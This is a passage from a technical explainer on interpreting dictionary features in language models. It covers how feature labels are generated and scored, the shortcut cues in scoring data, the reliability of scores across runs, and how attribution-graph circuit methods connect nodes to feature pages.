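| Top texts (Neuronpedia's labels) | 44.4 | 44.1 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Promoted tokens | 23.7 | 42.8 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| Tokens that steering changed | 25.4 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| Top texts and tokens that steering changed | 58.8 | 47.2 | 65.8 | 48.9 |

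Labels based only on output effects did a poor job of describing what makes these features fire. But using output effects along with the top texts raised the pass rate on the input test by 14 points for GPT-2 and 9 for Llama. The differences on the output test are small, and in GPT-2's residual stream the output-based labels did no better than Neuronpedia's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a clearer advantage for output-based labels in other dictionaries, so the benefit depends on the model and the layer. For instance, promoted tokens work less well in early layers.

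Output-based labels work even for features with no recorded activations, and so no example texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that counted as dead on Neuronpedia and built prompts from their promoted tokens and output-based labels. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. But output-based labels can describe only what a list of tokens can express, and a feature that tracks position in a text may have no meaningful promoted tokens.

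### Labels from weights and circuits

*Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, a method that derives labels from the fixed connections between transcoder features. It first finds the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with a feature's encoder. It then adds tokens from the labels of earlier features that have unusually strong connections to that feature. Many of these connections are noise, so the method runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature. The resulting label is a list of words, and producing it does not require another language model.

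Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these lists with Neuronpedia's labels on about 250 Gemma 2 2B features per layer. They measured clarity, meaning how well a language model could use a label to write texts that activate the feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. WeightLens scored higher in all ten layers they tested, for example 0.71 against 0.50 at layer 21. It scored lower in every layer on purity, which falls when a feature also fires on things outside its label, with 0.65 against 0.73 at layer 21. The words in a WeightLens label usually do activate the feature, but other things often activate it too.

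A layer-3 feature of Gemma 2 2B shows how both kinds of label can be partly right. Neuronpedia's label describes Python code that uses matplotlib, a plotting library. WeightLens found the word "receptor", which activates the feature on its own and appears in many of its top texts. It also found a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but discarded those words because they do not activate the layer-3 feature on their own. A reader would need both labels to know that the feature relates to both plotting code and receptors.

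WeightLens can label only features that respond to particular words regardless of context. It found confirmed words for 58.8% of GPT-2 features, 32.7% of Gemma features and 25.4% of Llama features. Neuronpedia's labels were also worse for the features WeightLens could not label, which suggests that those features are harder to describe by any method.

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues trace which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through attention. They show the labelling model only those tokens, along with any later output that the feature influenced. One layer-21 feature fires on "on" and certain verbs, so its activations alone would suggest the label "on", but its main effect is to help the model write phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of".

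With the strongest examples from 2.3 billion tokens, this tracing method produced labels with a clarity of 0.81 at layer 4, compared with 0.48 for Neuronpedia's labels. Labels based on top examples from the same tokens but without tracing reached 0.55, so the larger collection explains little of the gain. At layer 12, where many features depend heavily on context, the tracing method reached only 0.27. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features also takes about eight hours on a data-centre graphics processor, which makes the method impractical for a database with millions of features.

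### How people compare

OpenAI found in 2023 that people wrote better labels than GPT-4, and players of Neuronpedia's old game often did too. In 2024 EleutherAI reported that language models wrote labels similar to a person's. Paulo and colleagues likewise found little difference in quality among labels from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human.

This evidence is limited. In EleutherAI's comparison, one of the researchers labelled 35 features and the models labelled 350. Both studies also judged labels by how well another language model could use them, and people may not write labels for a model to use. EleutherAI notes that labels people consider good may need different scoring.

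A person can also investigate further, for example by checking a guess with the live test on the feature's page, and then change the label. In a standard pipeline, the labelling model usually gets one fixed set of examples and one attempt. Extra data and step-by-step reasoning do not necessarily help. EleutherAI found that they often led the model to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

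### When one label does not fit one feature

All these methods assume that a feature has a short description, which may not be true of some features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sorted the passages that activated each feature into groups, according to which circuits caused the activation. They found an average of 1.05 groups per feature at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B but 4.5 at layer 7. One layer-21 feature had separate groups for passages leading up to body parts, passages with dashes, and other medical passages. A label based on that feature's top examples would probably cover only the most common group.

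The number of groups depends on how finely the method divides the passages. For a feature that fires on colour words, one setting produced a single group, while a stricter one separated passages about white clothes from those about green or black containers. "Colours" is a good label for that feature, so a feature can have several groups but only one meaning.

Conversely, one concept can be spread over several features, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary they found two for the letter L, one that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and one for the uppercase. Both are easy to label, but someone who finds only one might label it "starts with L" and assume it fires on every token that starts with the letter.

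Chanin and colleagues also identified a less obvious problem, which they call feature absorption. In a layer-3 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. It does not fire on the token "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

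To see whether feature 1085 also carried the information about the letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the direction in activation space that best separates S-words from others (the "S direction"). Feature 1085's direction had a similarity of 0.12 to the S direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does, so it added about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 would have. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when they removed the S direction from the feature and repeated the ablation.

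This happens because training rewards the dictionary for using fewer features. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial data in which a general feature was present 25% of the time and a narrow one 5% of the time, always together with the general one. In 100 typical examples, an accurate dictionary would activate the general feature 25 times and the narrow one 5 times, for a total of 30 activations. The trained dictionary instead added the general feature's direction to the narrow feature and stopped activating the general feature in the 5 examples where both were present. It reconstructed the data equally well with only 25 activations, but its general feature missed a fifth of the cases it should detect. When the two features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered both correctly.

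Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including ones for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

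The labelling methods above are all poorly suited to detecting this problem. Example texts show only where a feature fires, so dozens of S-words for feature 6510 give a labelling model no indication that "short" is missing. Feature 1085's examples all contain some form of "short", so the obvious label is that word. If a researcher then found feature 1085 in a circuit for spelling, the label would be accurate but would not explain the feature's role there.

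## What a label's score measures

Some labels on feature pages have a score beside them, and papers on new dictionaries often report the average score of many labels. The score measures how well a language model, called the scorer, can use the label to predict where the feature fires in a set of test texts. It therefore depends on the scorer and the texts as well as on the label.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

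**Simulation** dates from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 neurons. The scorer reads the label and a text, and predicts the activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, over all tokens of all the test texts:

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

ā and p̄ are the average activation and the average prediction. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction does not change r, so the scorer has to match the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

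Suppose a text has five tokens with activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 2). The prediction (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) scores 0.97. The prediction (0, 10, 0, 0, 0) scores −0.32, even though the feature does fire in this text and the predicted peak is only one token too early.

**Detection** is more forgiving. The scorer reads whole passages and decides for each one whether the feature fires anywhere in it.

**Fuzzing** tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens already marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. The marks are on tokens where the feature fired in active examples, and on other tokens in inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues' instructions to the scorer include a practice case with a label about American football positions. The right answer is yes if "tight end" is marked, and no if "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence about coaches.

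The usual score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 Small have 20 active and 5 inactive examples per feature. If the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5, the score is:

BA = ½ × (18/20 + 3/5) = ½ × (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.75

Plain accuracy would be 21 out of 25, or 0.84. This is higher than the balanced accuracy because most of the examples are active, and the scorer did better on those. A scorer that accepted everything would have a plain accuracy of 0.80 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy is also coarse here because there are only five inactive examples. One more mistake on an inactive example lowers it by 0.1, while one more on an active example lowers it by 0.025.

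Some studies report AUROC instead, which is the probability that the scorer assigns higher confidence to a random active example than to a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, but they are not interchangeable. On one set of fuzzing examples, a scorer that Chen tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 and an AUROC of 0.949.

Detection and fuzzing became popular largely because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features using Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and at least $3,600 with simulation. For one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, their labels had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random labels had a median of 0.51 on both.

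### When the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels by several methods and compared the rankings with Spearman correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Fuzzing and simulation agreed fairly well (0.75), but detection agreed much less with simulation (0.44).

One layer-8 feature of Gemma 2 9B has a label describing web addresses that contain query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. The label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the marks were either on a link or on other text, so the scorer could answer correctly almost every time by recognising links. In the simulation test, the scorer had to predict which pieces of each address the feature fired on, and the label doesn't include that information.

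Another feature from the same layer scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the feature activates mostly in phrases such as "This is needed because". The scorer could match "is needed" to the label when those words were marked, but the label was too vague to work without the marks, since most English sentences contain such a verb.

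A label can therefore score well on one test and poorly on another, and the pattern of scores can help show what is wrong with it. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label describes the right tokens but not the contexts in which the feature fires on them.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages on which their features fired. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings (Spearman correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the raters judged how well a label described a given passage, so their ratings can't show whether a label is too broad.

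### Inactive examples that are too easy

Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a randomly chosen inactive passage usually has nothing in common with the active ones. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its label is "the word 'bank'". The scorer will accept the active passages, which all contain the word, and reject the random ones, which almost never do. The label gets a nearly perfect score even though it omits the condition about rivers. The test would need passages about savings banks to expose the mistake.

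Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest taking inactive examples from passages that activate a similar feature. They cite earlier work in which many labels did not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. The problem is likely to grow with dictionary size, because larger dictionaries contain more narrow features that fire on the same word, each in a different context.

Rarity also makes a label less reliable on ordinary text than a good score suggests. Suppose a feature fires in one passage out of a thousand, and a scorer using its label accepts 90% of the passages where the feature is active and rejects 95% of those where it is inactive. The balanced accuracy is 0.925. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would accept 90 of the 100 active ones, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones. The feature would therefore be inactive in 98% of the passages the scorer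 accepted.

Huang and colleagues had already found a gap of this kind in 2023, when they tested OpenAI's highest-confidence neuron labels more strictly. They also reported a missing causal effect, which simulation, detection and fuzzing can't reveal because these scores only compare a label with recorded activations. Paulo and colleagues propose a separate intervention score for labels that describe a feature's effect on the output.

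### High scores without reading the label

A scoring test can also go wrong if its active and inactive examples differ in ways unrelated to the feature. In a single-author preprint dated 30 October 2026, Chen looked for such differences. The main sample is 500 random features from one GPT-2 Small dictionary and 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B each did the scoring in 500 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in one. The preprint's code is to be released on publication.

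Chen compared these scorers with a simple rule that uses neither the label nor the words in the example. The rule accepts an example only if the ninth of its 17 tokens is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models, which were given the labels, averaged 0.838 on the same examples.

The rule succeeds because of how Neuronpedia's software prepares the examples. The software cuts each active example around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. It then marks every token with at least 30% of that example's highest activation, so the middle token almost always gets a mark. An inactive example has no peak to mark, so the software picks positions at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same value each time, so it marks the same positions in every inactive example for that feature, and these almost never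 include the middle token.

The number of marks is another cue. The software bases the number of marks in an inactive example on the average number of active tokens in the active examples. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software does not mark in the active examples, so inactive examples have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

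These results depend on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's current code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in inactive examples, because the stored activations determine everything else. If those positions were different each time, the middle token would be marked in about a fifth of inactive examples. The middle-token rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The result for the number of marks is more secure because it does not depend on their positions.

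Chen found similar cues elsewhere. The last row of the table gives correlations from simulation, and the others give balanced accuracy from fuzzing.

| Test data | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small, 1,001 runs | Accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Same runs | Use only the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
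| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | Use only the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Examples built with EleutherAI's current software | Reject if one particular position has a mark | 0.978 | not measured |
| OpenAI's texts for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity on the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The newer Gemma runs use longer passages, and the peak can be anywhere in them, so the middle token is no longer a cue. The rule based on it scores only 0.552. But inactive examples still have about twice as many marks as active ones. Another problem with EleutherAI's software is that the labelling model has already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

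The OpenAI result has a different cause. For each neuron, OpenAI's files list the five texts with the highest activations first, followed by random ones. A rule can therefore score well by predicting activity throughout the first five, without locating any active tokens. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. The comparison shows that a correlation of 0.160 proves little on these data. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which somewhat inflates its score.

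### Whether the shortcuts change any conclusions

A cue in the data does not prove that the language models relied on it. The best evidence comes from examples where the middle-token cue pointed to the wrong answer, but the first 50 features included only 16 of these for each scorer. The three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 active examples with no mark in the middle, and rejected all 5 inactive examples that had one. They seem to have ignored this cue, although 16 examples are too few to be sure. The number of marks is harder to rule out as a cue. Scorers tended to do better on features where counting marks also worked better, but this could be because features that fire sharply on one or two tokens are easier to describe.

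A shortcut that raises scores may raise them for all features alike and leave their order unchanged. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev made simulation predictions for 49 features on two sets of texts. One set was Neuronpedia's stored snippets, where the peak is usually in the middle. The other was longer passages of web text, cut so that the peak could be anywhere.

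Before the analysis, Chen wrote down that the shortcut would count as harmful only if the ranking of features on the stored snippets was more like the ranking produced by always predicting the middle token than like the ranking on the web passages. Its correlation was 0.51 with the middle-token ranking and 0.73 with the web-passage ranking, so the test did not show that the shortcut ranks features wrongly.

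The test also did not show that the rankings are right. It covered only simulation scores from one scorer on one dictionary, whereas Neuronpedia's stored scores come from fuzzing. When Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, it reliably detected harm only if the shortcut made up at least 70% of the mixture, so it could have missed a moderate reshuffling of the features.

Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the web passages, and 44 of the 49 features had lower scores. The web passages were also longer and a larger share of them were random, so the shortcut may explain only part of the fall.

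### Good scores for an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good scores show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

- one with every parameter replaced by random numbers, which had the same mean and variance as the originals in each matrix
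- one with the same replacement everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word had a different representation each time it appeared

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then scored the labels. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the three untrained versions overlapped across the layers. Only the control was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. This fits a 2023 Anthropic finding that label scores separated trained from random networks in a one-layer transformer.

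A feature from layer 24 of a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model shows how this is possible. It fires on the word "tasks", and its label describes nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. The label is roughly correct, so a scorer can use it to predict where the feature fires. But a network with random weights has learned nothing about work, so the feature shows only that the word "tasks" can still be told apart from other words at that layer.

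Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still passes on structure from its input, so an SAE that finds this structure is not making a mistake. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions, x = D z, where the columns of D are the directions and most of the strengths in z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

W x = (W D) z

The directions change from D to W D, but the same few strengths describe the result. Text has this kind of structure because each word is rare and enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. The control removes that consistency, and the scores fall sharply. A real layer also has nonlinear steps, but small experiments with random MLPs suggest that these steps preserve the structure and may even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preservation or strengthening matters more in full transformers.

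The trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, which the label scores do not reflect. In the trained models, this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed lower, because most features fired on one word or a few. Features that fired on many different words and still had accurate labels appeared only in the trained models.

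Heap and colleagues' finding limits what we can infer about a dictionary from its average score, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. A dictionary full of single-word features can score as well as one full of abstract concepts, because a label like "the word 'tasks'" is easy to get right.

### How much a score changes between runs

Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring of about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They changed one setting at a time and calculated how consistent each feature's score was:

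ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every feature keeps its score from run to run. It is 0.5 if one feature's score varies as much between runs as scores vary between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and an estimate can fall slightly below zero when scores have no consistency between runs. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

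| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random sample of texts from one collection | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when someone rewords a label, which is reassuring. Fuzzing scores do change, so they partly reflect wording rather than meaning. The most worrying result, in the second row, is that drawing another random sample from the same collection reorders the features almost completely, when it should make little difference. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as they would by chance.

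Low consistency between collections is easier to explain, because a feature may really behave differently on computer code than on encyclopedia articles. But this can't explain the whole effect, because the rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with the effect of changing the SAE type. The pipeline settings together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE type did, for every scoring method and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE type for less than 7%. They conclude that a difference in scores between two papers may come from the pipelines rather than the dictionaries.

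This conclusion matters more for single features than for averages. Random sampling noise tends to cancel out over hundreds of features, so the difference between two dictionaries' averages can still be meaningful if both were scored on the same texts with the same settings. The effect of changing the text collection does not cancel out this way. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across text collections, although average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The study used one scorer and one layer per model, and van der Ben and colleagues describe their estimates of the variance shares as approximate.

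Anyone who selects features for their high label scores should first repeat the scoring on several random samples. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is below 0.5. Comparing the labels from different runs is not an adequate substitute, because they remained similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

### Comparing a score with the right baselines

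A score becomes informative when compared with two others from the same examples: the score with a shuffled label (one that belongs to a different feature) and the score of the best rule that ignores the label. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats the best such rule and shuffling the labels removes the advantage.

Jev's average of 0.331 on web passages is much stronger evidence that the labels helped than its higher average of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets, because the baselines differ. On the web passages, shuffled labels scored 0.013, and the best fixed position for all features scored 0.015. On the snippets, always predicting the middle token scores about 0.72, so Jev's result there does not prove that the labels helped.

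An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, also scored higher on the web passages with real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019). But it did no better than a stricter baseline that used the true activations to pick the best position separately for each feature. On OpenAI's neurons, two other open models did not clearly score higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, so researchers may need to check a scorer before using it to judge labels.

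Chen also suggests starting test passages at random distances from the peak and including the beginning-of-sequence token when the model processes them. For simulation, Chen suggests separately reporting how well the scorer ranks tokens within each text, since it can raise the overall correlation just by recognising which texts are active.

For fuzzing, the marks in inactive examples should follow the same distribution as those in active ones. A simple bound shows why this would work. Any rule that looks only at the marks satisfies:

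BA ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the marks on active examples differ from those on inactive ones. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0, no rule that uses only the marks can do better than guessing on average. Copying the marks of a randomly chosen active example onto each inactive one would make TV 0. Chen derived this remedy mathematically but did not build or test such examples.

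Even with good baselines, a small test may not separate two plausible labels. Chen used Jev to score all 105 Neuronpedia labels for 49 features, most of which had two labels each. When Chen split the ten web passages for each feature in half, the two halves gave different best labels for roughly three features in ten. Rankings from the snippets and from the web passages differed about as often, so the difference between the two sets could be noise.

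Someone choosing among the four labels of the "Golden" feature would therefore need more than ten passages. They could score all four labels and a label from an unrelated feature on the same new texts, including texts about bridges, awards and dogs where the "Golden" feature is inactive. If one of the four scored highest in several independent samples, it would be the best of them at predicting where the feature fires in texts of that kind.

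## Looking up the components that a circuit method finds

Researchers studying one behaviour of a model often use a circuit method to choose which features to look up. How much the feature pages help depends partly on how the method chose those features.

### Estimating effects with gradients

The most direct way to measure a feature's effect is to change the feature and run the model again. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They reduce the model's answer to one number m, here the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". If a feature has strength a₁ on the first prompt and a₂ on the second, its effect is:

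effect = m(first prompt, with the feature set to a₂) − m(first prompt)

Measuring this takes a separate run for every feature. That is too slow for a search through many dictionaries, and Marks and colleagues use one for each attention block's output, each MLP's output and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. They therefore estimate the effect from a gradient, the rate at which m changes as the feature's strength changes:

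effect ≈ (gradient of m at a₁) × (a₂ − a₁)

One ordinary run of the model on each prompt gives the features' strengths. One backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients during training, then gives the gradients for all the features at once. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −1.5. The estimated effect is −1.5 × (0 − 2) = 3. Switching the feature off would move the model towards "are", so the feature supports "is".

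The estimate can be inaccurate when the gradient changes between a₁ and a₂. Suppose m stays flat until a feature's strength reaches 1 and then rises by 1 for each further unit. If the strength goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Marks and colleagues found that the simple formula underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They switched to integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the two strengths. In the example above, seven of the ten points lie above 1, so the average gradient is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

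The method keeps features whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold in size, and it filters the connections between features in the same way. When the prompts share a template, it averages the effects over many examples so that the circuit describes the task rather than a single answer. It then tests the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance.

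Circuits small enough to label by hand can explain much less of a model's performance. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and these preserved only 21% of the performance. The labels still formed a sensible account. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause after it, and others promoted matching verb forms.

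### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace a model's answer to a single prompt without a second prompt for comparison. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This replacement alone is too inaccurate for tracing, since in an 18-layer test model their largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only about half of a set of varied prompts.

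To study a given prompt, they correct the replacement by adding the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's at each layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the normalisation divisors at their values from the real run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

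Freezing these parts makes the route from one feature to the next linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's strength on this prompt and w(s→t) is a weight. To get the weight, the program follows the source's decoder direction through the residual stream and the frozen attention blocks to the target's layer, and multiplies the result by the target's encoder row. With a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is a sum over the layers that the source writes to before it reaches the target:

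w(s→t) = Σ d(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t)

In this formula, d(s, ℓ) is the source's decoder direction for layer ℓ, e(t) is the target's encoder row, and J(ℓ→t) is the matrix for the frozen route between them. The weight can differ between prompts because the attention patterns differ.

The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature of strength 4 contributes 2 through a weight of 0.5, a token's embedding contributes 1.3 and an unexplained remainder contributes 0.7, the input is 2 + 1.3 + 0.7 = 4. The edges are exact only for the corrected replacement model. The real model could reach the same output by another mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model.

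### Error nodes and pruning

Both methods include error nodes for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the Pythia-70M dictionaries, this error accounts for only 1 to 15% of the variance, but removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the model's performance.

An error node in an attribution graph has no feature page, and tracing stops there because the node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

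Graphs also need pruning, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The program first estimates how much each node influences the answer through all possible paths. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these scaled edges, the total influence over paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

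The calculation is easier to follow on a small graph with made-up numbers:

| Target | Incoming edges | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| The answer "Austin" | 6 from "say Austin", 2 from the token "Dallas" | 0.75, 0.25 |
| "Say Austin" feature | 3 from "Texas", 1 from the token "Dallas" | 0.75, 0.25 |
| "Texas" feature | 4 from the token "Dallas", 1 from an error node | 0.8, 0.2 |

The "Texas" feature affects the answer only through "say Austin", so its influence is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The error node's influence is a fifth of that, about 0.11. The token "Dallas" has three routes to the answer, which add up to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.89. This total is also the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. On one real prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder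 and 0.37 with one ordinary transcoder per layer.

The program then drops the nodes and edges with the least influence. For one prompt about an acronym, a mild setting left 236 nodes, the default left 55 and a strict one left 27. The completeness score, which measures the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58.

A node can survive pruning even if it works against the answer, because the calculation uses absolute values. A feature that pushes strongly against "Austin" can rank as high as one that pushes for it. The sign of the edge shows which way the feature pushes, so a reader should check it before opening the feature's page. Choosing a few dozen nodes from thousands of candidates also carries a statistical risk.

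### From a graph to the feature pages

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released an open-source library that builds these graphs. Neuronpedia runs it in the browser for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, so a reader can go from a prompt to a feature page without writing code:

1. The reader enters a prompt, for example "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The library finds the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if they already account for 95% of the probability, and traces the edges leading to them.
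2. The reader chooses how much influence to keep, and the site draws the pruned graph with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top.
3. Clicking a node shows which other nodes contribute most to it and which receive most from it. If the node is a feature, its top activating texts and promoted tokens appear alongside.
4. The reader writes a label for the node and pins it to a smaller diagram, where similar nodes can share one name.

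In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that, for this prompt, Gemma 2 2B first activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. The model appears to work out the state before its capital. But the graph also has shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas, so part of the answer may come from a simple association between the two cities. Someone who read only the feature pages would miss the shortcut, because those pages don't list the edges of a particular graph.

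Features in the early and late layers are often much easier to label than those in the middle, because many early features fire on a particular word and many late ones make the model more likely to output a particular word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at which other features each one connects to. They sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

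The address of a published graph shows how a node corresponds to a feature's page. Hanna and colleagues link to a graph for a reworded prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In this graph, node 20_15589_9 is feature 15589 at layer 20, active on token 9, "Dallas". They put it in a "Texas" group with five other nodes on the same token, from layers 4, 7, 14, 16 and 19. The layer and feature number lead to the feature's page, which has nothing corresponding to the token position.

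Hanna and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing the features. They built a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names. However, the changes were much larger than any that occur in the model's normal operation, so the result doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas features and how much on the shortcut.

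### A label covers a corpus, but a node belongs to one prompt

A feature's label summarises its behaviour over millions of tokens of text, while a node in a circuit represents the feature on a single token, with one strength and a particular set of edges. An accurate label can therefore omit the property that matters on the prompt being studied.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Anyone reading the features' pages would instead conclude that they concern the word "digital".

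A feature's top examples can even point to a different subject. In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature that contributes information about Jordan fires more strongly on the word "synergy". A label based on its strongest examples would probably mention synergy rather than Jordan. The researchers kept the feature in their "Michael Jordan" group because of what it did on the prompt.

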